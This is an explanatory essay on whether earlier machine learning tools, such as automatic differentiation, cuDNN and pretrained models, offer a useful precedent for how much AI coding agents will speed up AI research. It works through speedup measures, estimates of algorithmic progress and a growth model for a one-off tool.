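# What past machine learning tooling shifts do and do not imply for AI coding assistance

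## What is being compared, and what counts as a speedup?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from data rather than follow rules written by a programmer. Nearly every claim in the field rests on an experiment that somebody had to program and run, so the tools for doing this affect how fast the field moves. Researchers have changed those tools several times since the mid-2000s, by moving their calculations onto graphics processors, using software frameworks to do the calculus, and starting from models that other people had already trained. Language models that write code are the latest change. How much they will speed up AI research is in dispute, and one way to approach the question is to look at what happened after the earlier changes.

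### One project from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to train a small language model in less time. (People compete at this using a compact training program called NanoGPT, and keep a public list of records.) She first chooses a question, which is whether a new optimizer would help. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch of text. Next she designs an experiment that varies only the optimizer and keeps the data, model size and type of chip fixed. She plans several repeats, because two runs that start from different random numbers rarely give exactly the same result. To make the comparison fair, she also has to tune the old optimizer as carefully as the new one. Then she writes the code, perhaps forty lines for the optimizer itself and several hundred for settings, logging and plots. Finally, she runs the experiment and spends most of that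 time waiting for it to finish.

The new optimizer wins by a suspiciously large margin. The researcher spends a day looking for faults and finds that the new script was scoring the model on an easier slice of the test text. She fixes the script and interprets the corrected result. The new optimizer needs 10% fewer training steps, but each step takes 15% longer, so training takes 3.5% more time than before (0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035). She can write that up as a negative result or look for a faster version of the optimizer. When she decides which to spend the next month on, she is again choosing a research question.

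*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop on automating AI research, sorts this work by the two jobs that drive it at AI companies. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code, monitor the runs, fix bugs and build datasets. The jobs overlap, and there is little data on how the hours divide between them, which makes it harder to estimate how much research time is saved when coding takes less time.

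The chips she tied up while waiting are her *experiment compute*, the computing power spent on trial runs rather than on the final training of a model for release. She hoped to raise *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A method that reaches the same capability with half the training compute doubles algorithmic efficiency. According to Toner and colleagues, some companies already track the compute they need to reach a fixed training loss (a model's average error on its training data), which gives them one measure of how fast their research is moving.

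### The tools

*AI Frameworks*, a textbook chapter, gives most of the early dates. Torch, a library for building neural networks, appeared in 2002. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which allowed general programming on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of small calculations at once. The University of Montreal's Theano appeared the same year. It automatically worked out how each of a model's internal numbers should change to reduce its error, and it could run the arithmetic on a GPU. Berkeley's Caffe followed in 2013 with fast routines for image recognition. Google's TensorFlow (2015) could split one computation across many machines, and Facebook's PyTorch (2016) let researchers alter and inspect a model as it ran. Google's JAX followed in 2018. Shared pretrained models spread alongside the frameworks. Synced's *A Brief History of Deep Learning Frameworks* places the growth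 of "model zoos", public collections of such models, around 2015 and 2016. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, made reuse routine in work on text. Code completion by language model reached programmers in 2021, when GitHub previewed Copilot. *When AI builds itself* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, recounts that its staff were copying snippets out of chatbots from 2023 and that its coding agent, Claude Code, came out as a research preview in February 2025.

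A *tooling shift* is a change in a field's shared software or hardware that removes a kind of work most of its researchers used to do. For example, Theano automated the derivation of gradients, which researchers had been doing by hand. A *coding assistant* is a language model that suggests or writes code while a person directs each step. A *coding agent* writes, runs and corrects code over many steps without a person directing each one. The same product can serve as either, but one reason to draw the line at running code is that, by Anthropic's own count, the amount of code its engineers merged per day stayed flat through 2024 and began to climb only when the model could execute what it wrote.

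METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found four NanoGPT contest records from late 2025 and early 2026 that credit an agent alongside a person. All four agents were systems that particular teams had built for this sort of research, and METR judged their contributions relatively shallow so far.

### Three speedups from one tool

People who say that a tool makes research "three times faster" may mean several things. *Task speedup* is the time a given task takes without the tool divided by the time it takes with it. *Value uplift* is how much more useful work a person produces with the tool, including the effect of taking on different tasks. *Research speedup* is how much faster the field, or one laboratory, advances with the tool than without it.

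The three can differ widely. In a note on how people switch between tasks, METR (2026) imagines a software engineer who writes documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a body of code). Without AI, a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five. With AI, each takes one hour. METR assumes that the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so each kind of work is worth more when there is more of the other. Under that formula, the engineer does best by spending half the day on each, with or without AI. In an eight-hour day, the engineer produces 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request without AI, and 4 of each with it.

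| Quantity | Without the tool | With the tool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours for one pull request (task speedup) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Hours for the old day's tasks | 8 | 4.8 | 1.67 |
| Hours for the new day's tasks | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| Value of a day's work (value uplift) | 1.79 | 4 | 2.24 |

The middle rows show that the measured speedup depends on whether one times the tasks people chose before they had the tool or the tasks they choose with it. The old list leaves out the benefit of shifting towards work that the tool has made faster. The new list includes pull requests that nobody would have spent five hours on without the tool. METR shows that value uplift falls between the two ratios if people choose their tasks to get the most value and judge the tool's savings correctly. If they misjudge the savings, it can fall outside that range. Similarly, in measuring the cost of living, last year's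 shopping basket and this year's give the two bounds on the true change.

Speeding up each person's work doesn't speed up a laboratory by the same amount, because research also uses compute. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, cites a rough rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the speedup in research and development is the labour speedup to the power 0.55, times the growth in compute to the power 0.45. If everyone at a laboratory gets the tool in the table and the stock of chips stays the same, the research speedup is 2.24^0.55, or about 1.56. A true fivefold speedup on a task therefore makes the laboratory about one and a half times as fast. The exponents are one person's estimate and the result depends heavily on them, but the laboratory will probably speed up less than its staff as long as experiments have to wait for chips. Raffel, in *How LLMs could be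 used to make research better, rather than worse*, also hopes that agents will let researchers try more ideas in parallel, provided they have the compute.

"Half the day" is ambiguous because coding's share of the day can be measured with or without the tool. In a study of its own staff's sessions with Claude Code, METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with a fourfold time saving and four hours in meetings, for an overall gain of 2.5. Those hours are counted with the tool in use, so the same output would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without it. If coding had filled half of an eight-hour day before the tool arrived, the same fourfold saving would have cut the day to five hours, a gain of only 1.6.

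Real workers also report a larger gain in speed than in value. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median reported gain was a factor of 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the wording. METR has reasons to think these self-reports are too high, but one would expect the gain in speed to be the larger of the two. METR gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, but the project could have done without it.

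### Arguing from precedent

Reasoning from a reference class means starting with an estimate based on the record of similar cases, then adjusting it for known differences. For example, someone estimating how long a new kitchen will take could add up the time for plumbing, tiling and the other tasks, or they could ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took and add a little for an awkward wall. The neighbours' figure is often the better starting point because it already includes delays that nobody would have thought to list.

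Comparing AI coding assistance with past tooling shifts is tempting partly because direct evidence settles so little. The comparison at least gives people who disagree a common starting point. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect rapid automation of AI research and people who expect a plateau can each fit the other side's evidence into their own view. For example, when a model fumbles with a mouse and keyboard, some see a limit on general intelligence, while others see a flaw in the surrounding software that will soon be fixed.

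The precedents also closely resemble AI coding assistance. They come from the same field and the same sort of people, and each tool shortened the path from an idea to a running experiment. Many less similar cases are available, and Toner and colleagues mention two that sceptics cite, the move from machine code to modern programming languages and the move from paper to spreadsheets. But we can learn little from spreadsheets about what happens when experiments have to wait for scarce chips.

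Few past tools are close precedents, and some of those are related. PyTorch grew out of Torch, and Synced traces TensorFlow's programming style to Theano, so half a dozen names may amount to two or three independent cases. The list also leaves out frameworks that lost. Microsoft stopped active development of its CNTK framework, and the team behind the Chainer framework moved to PyTorch, but hardly anyone cites either as a precedent. A list of only winners sets the starting estimate too high for a tool picked at random. This bias probably matters less for coding agents than for an untried product, because coding agents are already in wide use.

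A past case is similar enough to serve as a precedent if it resembles the new one in whatever drives the quantity being predicted. For research speedup, that means the stages the tool shortens, the limits on the stages it leaves alone, and whether the tool stays much the same while people use it. It matters little that Theano and a coding agent both involve Python, but a great deal if both leave an optimizer researcher waiting for the same chips. If the differences are so large that the adjustment for them is larger than the starting estimate, the precedent no longer helps, and one might as well argue directly from the mechanism.

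### One more tool, or a new kind of researcher?

Many people see AI coding as the latest in a long series of tools that reduce the work of writing code. Their best argument comes from Fred Brooks, quoted in the blog post *Let's talk about LLMs*, who held that the hard part of building software is specifying, designing and testing the idea, and that the labour of expressing it in code is secondary. If that labour takes up a share *a* of all effort, eliminating it multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − *a*), which is a factor of 2 if the share is half, and 10 only if it is nine-tenths. Earlier tools have already reduced the share. On this view, a coding agent continues what Theano began, and people still have to notice when a new optimizer's advantage is suspiciously large. Evidence from ordinary software supports this view. Demirer and Musolff found that a 180% rise in coding activity came with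 only a 30% rise in releases.

The opposing intuition is that AI differs from earlier tools because no framework ever proposed an experiment. Anthropic, which sells these tools and so has an interest in the answer, argues that ideas as large as the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. It says models can already do much of this work, and that judgment about what to try may be another skill they lack for a while and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. Even if they never acquire it, Anthropic argues, a researcher who only sets direction can still steer far more work than before.

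The sceptical view is the more accurate description of the tools in mid-2026, judging by Anthropic's own account. Anthropic acknowledges large gaps in the tools' ability to choose goals and reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck. The sceptical view is weaker as a forecast, because it assumes that the boundary between the engineer's tasks and the scientist's will hold, and earlier tools never tested that boundary. The precedents are fairly direct evidence about an agent that writes and debugs the optimizer script, but they provide no starting estimate for one that decides whether the optimizer was worth a month's work.

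## What work did earlier machine learning tools remove?

Automatic differentiation, GPU libraries and pretrained models are three earlier shifts documented well enough to show which tasks they removed from researchers' work. Each task came between having an idea and seeing a result, and most of the rest of the project stayed the same.

### Gradients by hand and by machine

A neural network learns through many small corrections to its weights, the internal numbers that turn an input into an output. To make a correction, the training program needs the gradient, which measures how much the error would change with a slight increase in each individual weight. Someone has to work out a formula for the gradient.

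Take a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit multiplies its input *x* by a weight *w* and passes the product through tanh, a curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so *h* = tanh(*wx*). The output *y* is *h* times a second weight *v*, added up over all the hidden units. If the correct answer is *t*, a common measure of error is *E* = ½(*y* − *t*)². The chain rule of calculus then gives two formulas:

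- ∂*E*/∂*v* = (*y* − *t*) × *h*
- ∂*E*/∂*w* = (*y* − *t*) × *v* × (1 − *h*²) × *x*

The second formula gives the effect of a small change in *w* on the error. The change is multiplied by *x* on the way into tanh, by 1 − *h*² in tanh, by *v* at the output weight, and by *y* − *t* at the error. With a single hidden unit and *x* = 2, *w* = 0.275, *v* = 3 and *t* = 2, *h* is about 0.5 and *y* is 1.5. The gradient is −0.25 for *v* and −2.25 for *w*, so raising either weight would reduce the error.

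If the researcher forgets the factor 1 − *h*², she gets −3 instead of −2.25 for *w*. The sign is still right, so the network still learns, but its steps are the wrong size, and she may conclude that her new design is mediocre when the fault is in her algebra. Her formulas also apply only to this design. If she replaces tanh with another curve, one factor changes. If she adds a second hidden layer, each early weight affects the error along many paths, and she has to add up the effects along all of them and then write matching code. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) describes this work as slow and prone to error, and as a considerable effort that researchers repeated when they introduced new models.

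You can avoid the algebra by nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network, but this is too slow to be practical for a large network. A benchmark in *Theano* (Bergstra, Breuleux and colleagues, 2010) used a network with 784 inputs, 500 hidden units and 10 outputs. It has 397,000 weights, so each correction would need about 397,000 extra runs.

Automatic differentiation gets the exact gradient from one run forward and one pass back. The framework records each basic operation as the program carries it out. It then starts from the error and works backwards, applying a stored rule for the derivative of each operation. For the small network, the record looks like this, with the right-hand column filled in from the bottom up:

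| Operation recorded | Value | Derivatives worked out going back |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = *w* × *x* | 0.55 | ∂*E*/∂*w* = −1.125 × 2 = −2.25 |
| *h* = tanh(*a*) | 0.5 | ∂*E*/∂*a* = −1.5 × (1 − 0.5²) = −1.125 |
| *y* = *v* × *h* | 1.5 | ∂*E*/∂*h* = −0.5 × 3 = −1.5, and ∂*E*/∂*v* = −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 |
| *E* = ½(*y* − *t*)² | 0.125 | ∂*E*/∂*y* = 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 |

The framework's developers wrote the rule for tanh once, for every user, so nobody has to derive anything for the new network. When a number feeds into several later operations, the framework adds up the gradient contributions from each. According to Baydin and colleagues, computing a gradient this way typically takes two to three times as long as running the function, however many weights there are. In their test on a function of 50 variables, the gradient took 1.96 times as long as the function by this method and 28.6 times as long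 by nudging.

Theano and PyTorch do this at different moments. Theano applies the rules before anything runs and produces a second set of formulas for the gradient. PyTorch records the operations afresh on every run, so a model can contain ordinary loops and branches that differ from one input to the next. Either way, the user writes very little. Bergstra and colleagues printed a complete program that trains a simple classifier in 32 lines, and the gradient takes up one of them. (The classifier has no hidden layer and learns from four random examples, so its gradient would have been easy to derive by hand.)

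Automatic differentiation eliminates dropped factors, wrong signs and gradients that no longer match an edited model, barring faults in the framework itself. Mistakes in the model and in the error measure remain, because the framework differentiates whatever program it gets. If a researcher scores her model on the wrong data, the framework still computes a correct gradient, but of the wrong quantity. Baydin and colleagues also describe subtler problems, such as rounding errors when large numbers nearly cancel, and code that approximates a function well but its derivative poorly.

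The history of automatic differentiation also suggests that a tool can exist for decades before it saves most researchers any work. Neural-network software with automatic differentiation built in dates from 1988, yet Baydin and Pearlmutter (2014) still complained in *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* that people in the field made little use of the available tools.

PyTorch mainly made models easier to write and debug. Its users could print an intermediate value or step through a model with a standard Python debugger, which was hard to do in frameworks that fixed the whole calculation in advance. Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019), in *PyTorch*, considered a 10% loss of running speed acceptable in exchange for a much simpler tool. PyTorch's speed was within 17% of the fastest framework's on all six models they tested. They attributed this to the frameworks using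 the same Nvidia libraries for most of the calculation. Switching to PyTorch therefore probably saved researchers much more working time than computing time.

When a tool computed the gradient, a researcher still had to choose a question, design the model and its error measure, prepare the data, tune the settings, wait for the run and decide what the result meant.

### From hand-written GPU code to a library call

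Running a neural network quickly on a GPU used to take a specialist. The best-known case is AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote their own GPU code for convolution and all the other operations needed to train it (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012).

Convolution slides a small grid of weights across a picture and takes a weighted sum at each position. *cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) describes this as seven nested loops, and a competent programmer could write those without much trouble. But one of the layers used for testing in the paper needs about 62 billion multiplications to process 128 pictures. To do this fast, the programmer has to decide which numbers to hold in the chip's small on-board memory and when to fetch the next ones, and the best answer changes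 with each generation of chips.

cuDNN is Nvidia's library of ready-made routines for this work. With it, a researcher could train a standard image network without writing any parallel code, and users of the Caffe framework could switch it on with a single setting at installation. The same routines reached 23–35% of peak speed on one Nvidia chip and 30–51% on a newer one, with no retuning by the user.

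cuDNN made training modestly faster. Chetlur and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.36 in Caffe, which cut training time by 26%. cuDNN ran at 0.8 to 2.25 times the speed of cuda-convnet2, a later version of Krizhevsky's own code, so people already using the best hand-written code sometimes lost speed by switching. Most of the benefit went to people who could not have written such code, or who would have spent months learning how.

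Larger figures come from comparisons with weaker alternatives. Since at least 2010, Theano had let users move a program to the GPU without rewriting it, and Bergstra and colleagues reported speedups of up to 44 times. That figure compares Theano on a GPU with Torch 5 on an ordinary processor. Torch's designer told them he had built Torch for flexibility rather than speed. In the same test, Theano ran only 5.8 times faster on the GPU than on the processor, and the GPU used lower-precision arithmetic.

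Much of the work on AlexNet would have remained even with a GPU library. Hsu (2025), a historian at the Computer History Museum, writes in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that Krizhevsky had already written GPU code for a smaller image dataset before he started on ImageNet. He extended it to use two GPUs, then spent about a year adjusting the network and retraining it on a computer in his bedroom. The final network took five to six days to train, so about 66 runs of that length would fit in a year, one after another. cuDNN would have spared him much of the programming, but he would still have had to work out what to change between runs, and at the speeds measured in 2014 the runs would not have been dramatically shorter.

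Replacing tanh with a simpler function probably saved the team more training time than the library would have. The new function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a test on a small network, it cut the number of training steps needed to reach a given error by a factor of six. Krizhevsky and colleagues said they could not have experimented with such large networks without it.

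GPUs themselves, as distinct from the libraries, shortened the wait for results. Automatic differentiation did little to shorten it, except by replacing slower ways of computing gradients. But researchers could use the extra speed to train bigger models. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the memory on their chips and the training time they were willing to tolerate limited the size of their network, which suggests that with faster chips they would have trained a larger one and waited just as long. Neither the chips nor the libraries helped with choosing the question, labelling the pictures, picking the settings or interpreting the result.

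### From training from scratch to fine-tuning

Suppose a researcher in 2011 wanted a program to recognise 20 species of bird and had 100 pictures of each. If she trained a large network from scratch, it would probably memorise her 2,000 pictures and do badly on new ones. AlexNet had this problem even with 1.2 million labelled pictures, because it had 60 million weights. Its designers had to add shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures to the training data. They also had to switch off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, which roughly doubled the number of steps.

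With a pretrained model, the researcher starts from a network that somebody else has trained on a large general collection. She replaces AlexNet's last layer, which turns 4,096 numbers into scores for 1,000 kinds of object, with a new one that produces 20 scores and has about 82,000 weights. The other 56 million or so weights start from their trained values, which already pick out edges, textures and shapes. She then fine-tunes the network by training it briefly on her own pictures with small corrections. She needs far fewer labelled pictures and avoids most of the five or six days of training.

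The saving was similar for text. Google's researchers reported that pretraining the smaller version of BERT took four days on 16 of Google's own AI chips, or about 1,500 chip-hours. Others could start from the finished model and reproduce any of the team's results in at most an hour on four chips.

These figures measure computing time and exclude the time used for the original training. When a framework derives gradients automatically, nobody has to do that job again, but a pretrained model still requires someone to collect the data and pay for the long training run. The saving comes from many users sharing the result. Researchers who study pretraining itself save nothing. For example, a researcher testing whether a new optimizer trains language models faster has to train from scratch, because a finished model has already been through the process being tested.

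The bird researcher still has to decide that birds are worth studying, label her 2,000 pictures, adjust the fine-tuning and check the errors. She now also has to choose among the available models and make sure that her test pictures were not in the model's training data.

### Did the tools remove only accidental difficulty?

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) divided programming into essential work, which is devising the concepts behind a program, and accidental work, which is expressing those concepts in code and fitting them to the machine's limits of memory and speed. By "accidental" he meant incidental to the real problem. He held that most of the big gains in software productivity had come from removing artificial barriers to accidental work, such as awkward languages and a shortage of machine time.

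Deriving a gradient is accidental work in this sense. Once the researcher has fixed the model and the error measure, there is one right answer, and finding it involves no decision about the research. Hand-tuning GPU code is not always as accidental as it looks, because hardware limits can affect the model's design, as they did with AlexNet. The network was too big for one GPU with three gigabytes of memory, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split it across two and let the halves exchange information only at certain layers. They then had to determine by experiment which layers to connect.

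Pretrained models fit the distinction worst. Someone who downloads one accepts another team's decisions about the architecture and training data, which Brooks would surely have counted as essential. So at least one earlier tool removed part of the design work, by letting people reuse an existing design.

The time that accidental work takes also affects which ideas people try. Suppose one unusual architecture in 20 is worth having, and each takes ten days of deriving and coding gradients and two days of testing. A researcher would spend an average of 240 days per success, so she would sensibly stick to standard designs. If a framework eliminates the ten days, the average falls to 40 days and the unusual designs start to look attractive. A survey of her working hours before the framework arrived would have shown hardly any time spent on difficult gradients, because she was avoiding the projects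 that needed them. Brooks's ceiling on the gain, which depends on accidental work's share of current effort, would therefore have been far too low.

Better tools seem to have influenced which designs researchers tried. Baydin and colleagues argue that general-purpose automatic differentiation makes it much simpler to build designs like the neural Turing machine, a network that learns to read from and write to a separate memory, and trainable versions of data structures such as stacks and queues. Paszke and colleagues give the example of generative adversarial networks, in which two models train against each other with two separate error measures, which would be awkward in a rigid framework. Both groups were promoting their tools, and neither showed that the new designs would have arrived later without them. Still, it would be surprising if making ideas so much easier to try had no effect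 on which ones people tried.

Earlier machine learning tools made it reasonable for people to propose stranger architectures, which weakens the claim that the tools affected only the typing of code. The tools did not generate any of the new architectures; software that searches for architectures automatically was a separate development.

### What nobody measured

The people who built these tools measured computing speed much more carefully than researchers' time. Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial comparing how long researchers took with and without one of the tools. Paszke and colleagues acknowledged that the effect of PyTorch's design on ease of use was hard to measure, so they instead counted how often papers mentioned PyTorch and its rivals. They noted that 296 submissions to a single machine learning conference in 2019 mentioned PyTorch. *Theano* (Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues,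 2016) lists 38,000 downloads of the software in a month, more than 3,000 members of a user mailing list and around 250 code contributors.

Such counts are decent evidence that researchers found the tools useful, since nobody forced them to switch, but poor evidence of how many hours the tools saved. A tool that saves 10% of the hours on a project could spread as widely as one that saves 60%, especially when people also choose a framework because their colleagues use it and much other software works with it.

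The remaining evidence is people's recollections. Those who lived through the change may say that frameworks cut the work on a new model from months to minutes. That could be true of the gradient work for some complicated model, but it probably compares the worst case before frameworks with the best case after. It is also unclear whether the "months" include designing the model, which is work that frameworks do not remove. The account of Krizhevsky spending a year adjusting AlexNet is better supported, because Hsu had clarifications from Krizhevsky himself, but it was also given more than a decade later.

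How much automatic differentiation sped up the task of getting a correct gradient is not known even roughly, because nobody measured it at the time. The speedup could have been threefold or thirtyfold. A trial would have been easy enough to run in 2010, by giving 40 graduate students the same unfamiliar model, letting half of them use Theano, and timing everyone until they had a correct gradient. The same trial would be much harder to interpret today, because few researchers still practise deriving gradients by hand, and the group without the tool would be slower than their predecessors were. The saving on a whole project is also unknown, because it depends on how much of the project the gradient used to take up, which nobody recorded either.

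## If progress stayed steady through earlier tooling shifts, did the tools matter?

Several groups have estimated how fast the field's algorithms improved while frameworks were spreading, though nobody timed researchers before and after they adopted frameworks. Improvement looks fairly steady in these estimates, with no clear jump when TensorFlow or PyTorch arrived. This suggests an argument that AI coding tools won't speed up progress much either, because frameworks saved researchers a lot of labour and the pace stayed about the same.

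The argument works only if the estimates are good enough to show a jump and if a tool that mattered would have caused a visible one, and neither condition holds very well.

### How fast algorithms have improved

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed test results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It fitted a formula in which a model's error falls with more weights, more training text and a later publication date, and used the effect of the date to measure improvement in algorithms. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, so algorithmic efficiency rose nearly threefold a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of 1.8 to 6.3 times.

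Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small Transformers with individual improvements switched off and compared them with the LSTM, an older design for language models. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two each. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of compute, from 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target to 29 times less for a harder one. They extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated that switching to the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, and that a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text reduced it by another factor of 3.7. Those two changes make up 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of their estimated total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year. The extrapolation is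 long, since their largest Transformer had only 29 million weights.

If they are right, the trend doesn't measure a flow of new ideas. Suppose a company adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then changed nothing except its training budget, which it increased every year. Its algorithmic efficiency would rise each year when measured against the LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but would stay flat when measured against the company's own 2018 methods. Budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year, so steady growth in spending could have produced much of the smooth curve even if the ideas came in bursts.

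Both of these estimates cover only pretraining. In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the wider evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. His best guess for all stages of training combined is about tenfold growth a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. He also thinks that much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Estimates of this type, including one of Ho's own, assume that all laboratories have equally good software at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than estimated, an objection Ho takes seriously.

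A simpler measure gives a similar figure for pretraining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Probably the most anyone can claim is that algorithmic efficiency improves severalfold a year, perhaps more.

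### Could the estimates hide a jump?

The trend in the 2024 study looks smooth partly because Ho and colleagues assumed a single constant rate of improvement for the whole period. They also tested for a change by letting the rate differ before and after a cutoff year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress came out faster after every cutoff, but usually only slightly. The difference was large only when the cutoff was the start of 2017.

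That result is weak evidence that frameworks sped up progress, even though PyTorch was then new and TensorFlow was just over a year old. The Transformer also appeared in 2017, the data from before then are sparse, and a real and lasting change should have shown up more clearly at the neighbouring cutoffs too. Ho and colleagues concluded that they had no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, but that their test had too little statistical power to exclude a weaker one.

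A tool could have doubled what researchers got from every chip, and the data would look much as they do. Suppose efficiency triples every year and PyTorch gave the field a one-off doubling at the start of 2017. Over the next six years, efficiency would rise by a factor of 1,458 instead of 729. That averages 3.4 times a year instead of 3, and shortens the time for compute needs to halve from 7.6 months to 6.9. Ho and colleagues' confidence interval for that halving time is almost ten months wide, much larger than the difference PyTorch would have made.

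It is also unclear when a jump should appear. The textbook *AI Frameworks* dates Theano to 2007 and Caffe to 2013, while *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025) gives 2010 and 2014. Researchers took years to adopt each framework, which would spread any jump over several years. Theano and CUDA both came out before the data begin in 2012, so these estimates can't compare progress before and after either one.

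Progress has also been fairly smooth in some fields outside machine learning. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) quote an earlier review by Grace of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Grace found that improvements in many of these areas were small and formed a fairly smooth curve over the years, though the data were noisy. Programmers in those fields presumably changed their tools as well.

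### Three explanations for a steady trend

Even if progress were perfectly steady and perfectly measured, the tools might have mattered little, helped cause that progress, or kept it from slowing down.

Perhaps deriving gradients and writing GPU code never held the field back much, and the important advances would have come at about the same time anyway. The results of Gundlach and colleagues partly support this view, since two changes and a lot of spending explain most of the gain they measured. But their experiments measured how much compute a successful idea saved, not how much work it took to find. Researchers probably tried designs that failed before they came up with the Transformer, and better tools let researchers get through such failures faster.

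Eric Drexler, a technologist best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, gives the tools a much larger role. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he argues that by automating the derivation of gradients, Theano and its successors turned neural networks from a specialist practice into a discipline that many people could enter. He says this change, combined with large datasets and GPUs, set off the deep learning boom. If he is right, looking for a jump in a series that starts in 2012 is a mistake, because the tools helped start the progress that the series measures.

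Drexler offers no measurements, and the timing weakens the claim about gradients. AlexNet, an early success of the boom, used hand-written code to compute its gradients, and in 2015 Baydin and colleagues wrote that automatic differentiation had only just begun to catch on. Automatic differentiation therefore probably did little to start the boom, though it may have done a lot to widen it. The case for GPUs is stronger, since AlexNet depended on them. Drexler writes that relaxing a single bottleneck brings only incremental change, so he isn't claiming that automatic differentiation would have achieved much alone.

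The remaining possibility is that progress would have slowed without new tools. The model for this comes from economics. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. In *AI and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2025) points out that electricity, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during that time without changing this rate. One of his explanations is that ideas get harder to find, so the benefits of electricity alone would have run out, and it took later technologies to keep growth at 2%. Steady growth would then be a sign of how much these technologies contributed.

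Economists dispute whether ideas are getting harder to find. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes work by Fort and coauthors, who find that companies get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to, and that something else is holding down company growth. For AI, though, the growth in inputs is fairly good evidence that progress is getting harder. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies have grown by a factor of two to three a year, and the world's stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3. If ideas were as easy to find as ever, this much extra effort should have sharply accelerated algorithmic progress, unless the new researchers mostly duplicated each other's work.

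The same numbers suggest that no single framework contributed much to the offset. If research effort triples every year for a decade, it doubles about 16 times. A tool that doubles the output of every researcher and chip adds one more doubling. Effort probably grew more slowly in the 2010s, so the tool's share would have been larger then, but hiring and chips would still have accounted for most of the offset.

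### What a one-off tool does in the Jones model

Jones published a model in 1995 that makes the idea precise, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. Write *A* for algorithmic efficiency and *R* for *research effort*, the combined input of people, AI labour and experiment compute. Leaving out a constant, the growth rate of efficiency is

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ / *A*^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps at a given moment, and is below 1 if people get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. When β is positive and effort stays constant, the right-hand side shrinks as *A* rises, so growth slows.

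For growth to stay steady, the top and bottom of the fraction have to rise at the same rate. That happens when efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as effort. Economists call this ratio the return to research. A return of 1 means that doubling all the research effort ever spent doubles efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing one growth rate by the other. Efficiency and effort both roughly triple each year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. (They use logarithms because growth compounds.)

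Suppose a new tool permanently doubles research effort, so that every hour and every chip does the work of two. The tool never improves after that, and staff and chips keep growing as before. The arithmetic is easiest if λ and β are both 1, because each year's gain in efficiency is then proportional to that year's effort. If efficiency starts at 1 and would triple every year without the tool, the yearly gains would be 2, 6, 18 and 54. The tool doubles them to 4, 12, 36 and 108.

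| Years since the tool arrived | Efficiency without it | Efficiency with it | Growth in the past year with it | Lead over the old path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – | none |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5.0× | 5.6 months |
| 2 | 9 | 17 | 3.4× | 6.9 months |
| 3 | 27 | 53 | 3.1× | 7.4 months |
| 4 | 81 | 161 | 3.0× | 7.5 months |

Growth jumps in the first year and is almost back to normal by the third. The tool still works as well as it did on the first day, but researchers have used up the easier ideas sooner and now face harder ones. Even so, efficiency ends up at twice what it would have been without the tool. When efficiency triples every year, doubling takes ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 years, or 7.6 months, so from then on every advance arrives that much earlier.

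With lower exponents, the jump is smaller and fades more slowly. If λ and β are both 0.5, efficiency grows by a factor of 4.1 in the first year, 3.5 in the second and 3.3 in the third, and the lead eventually reaches the same size. That pattern would be even harder to spot in noisy data.

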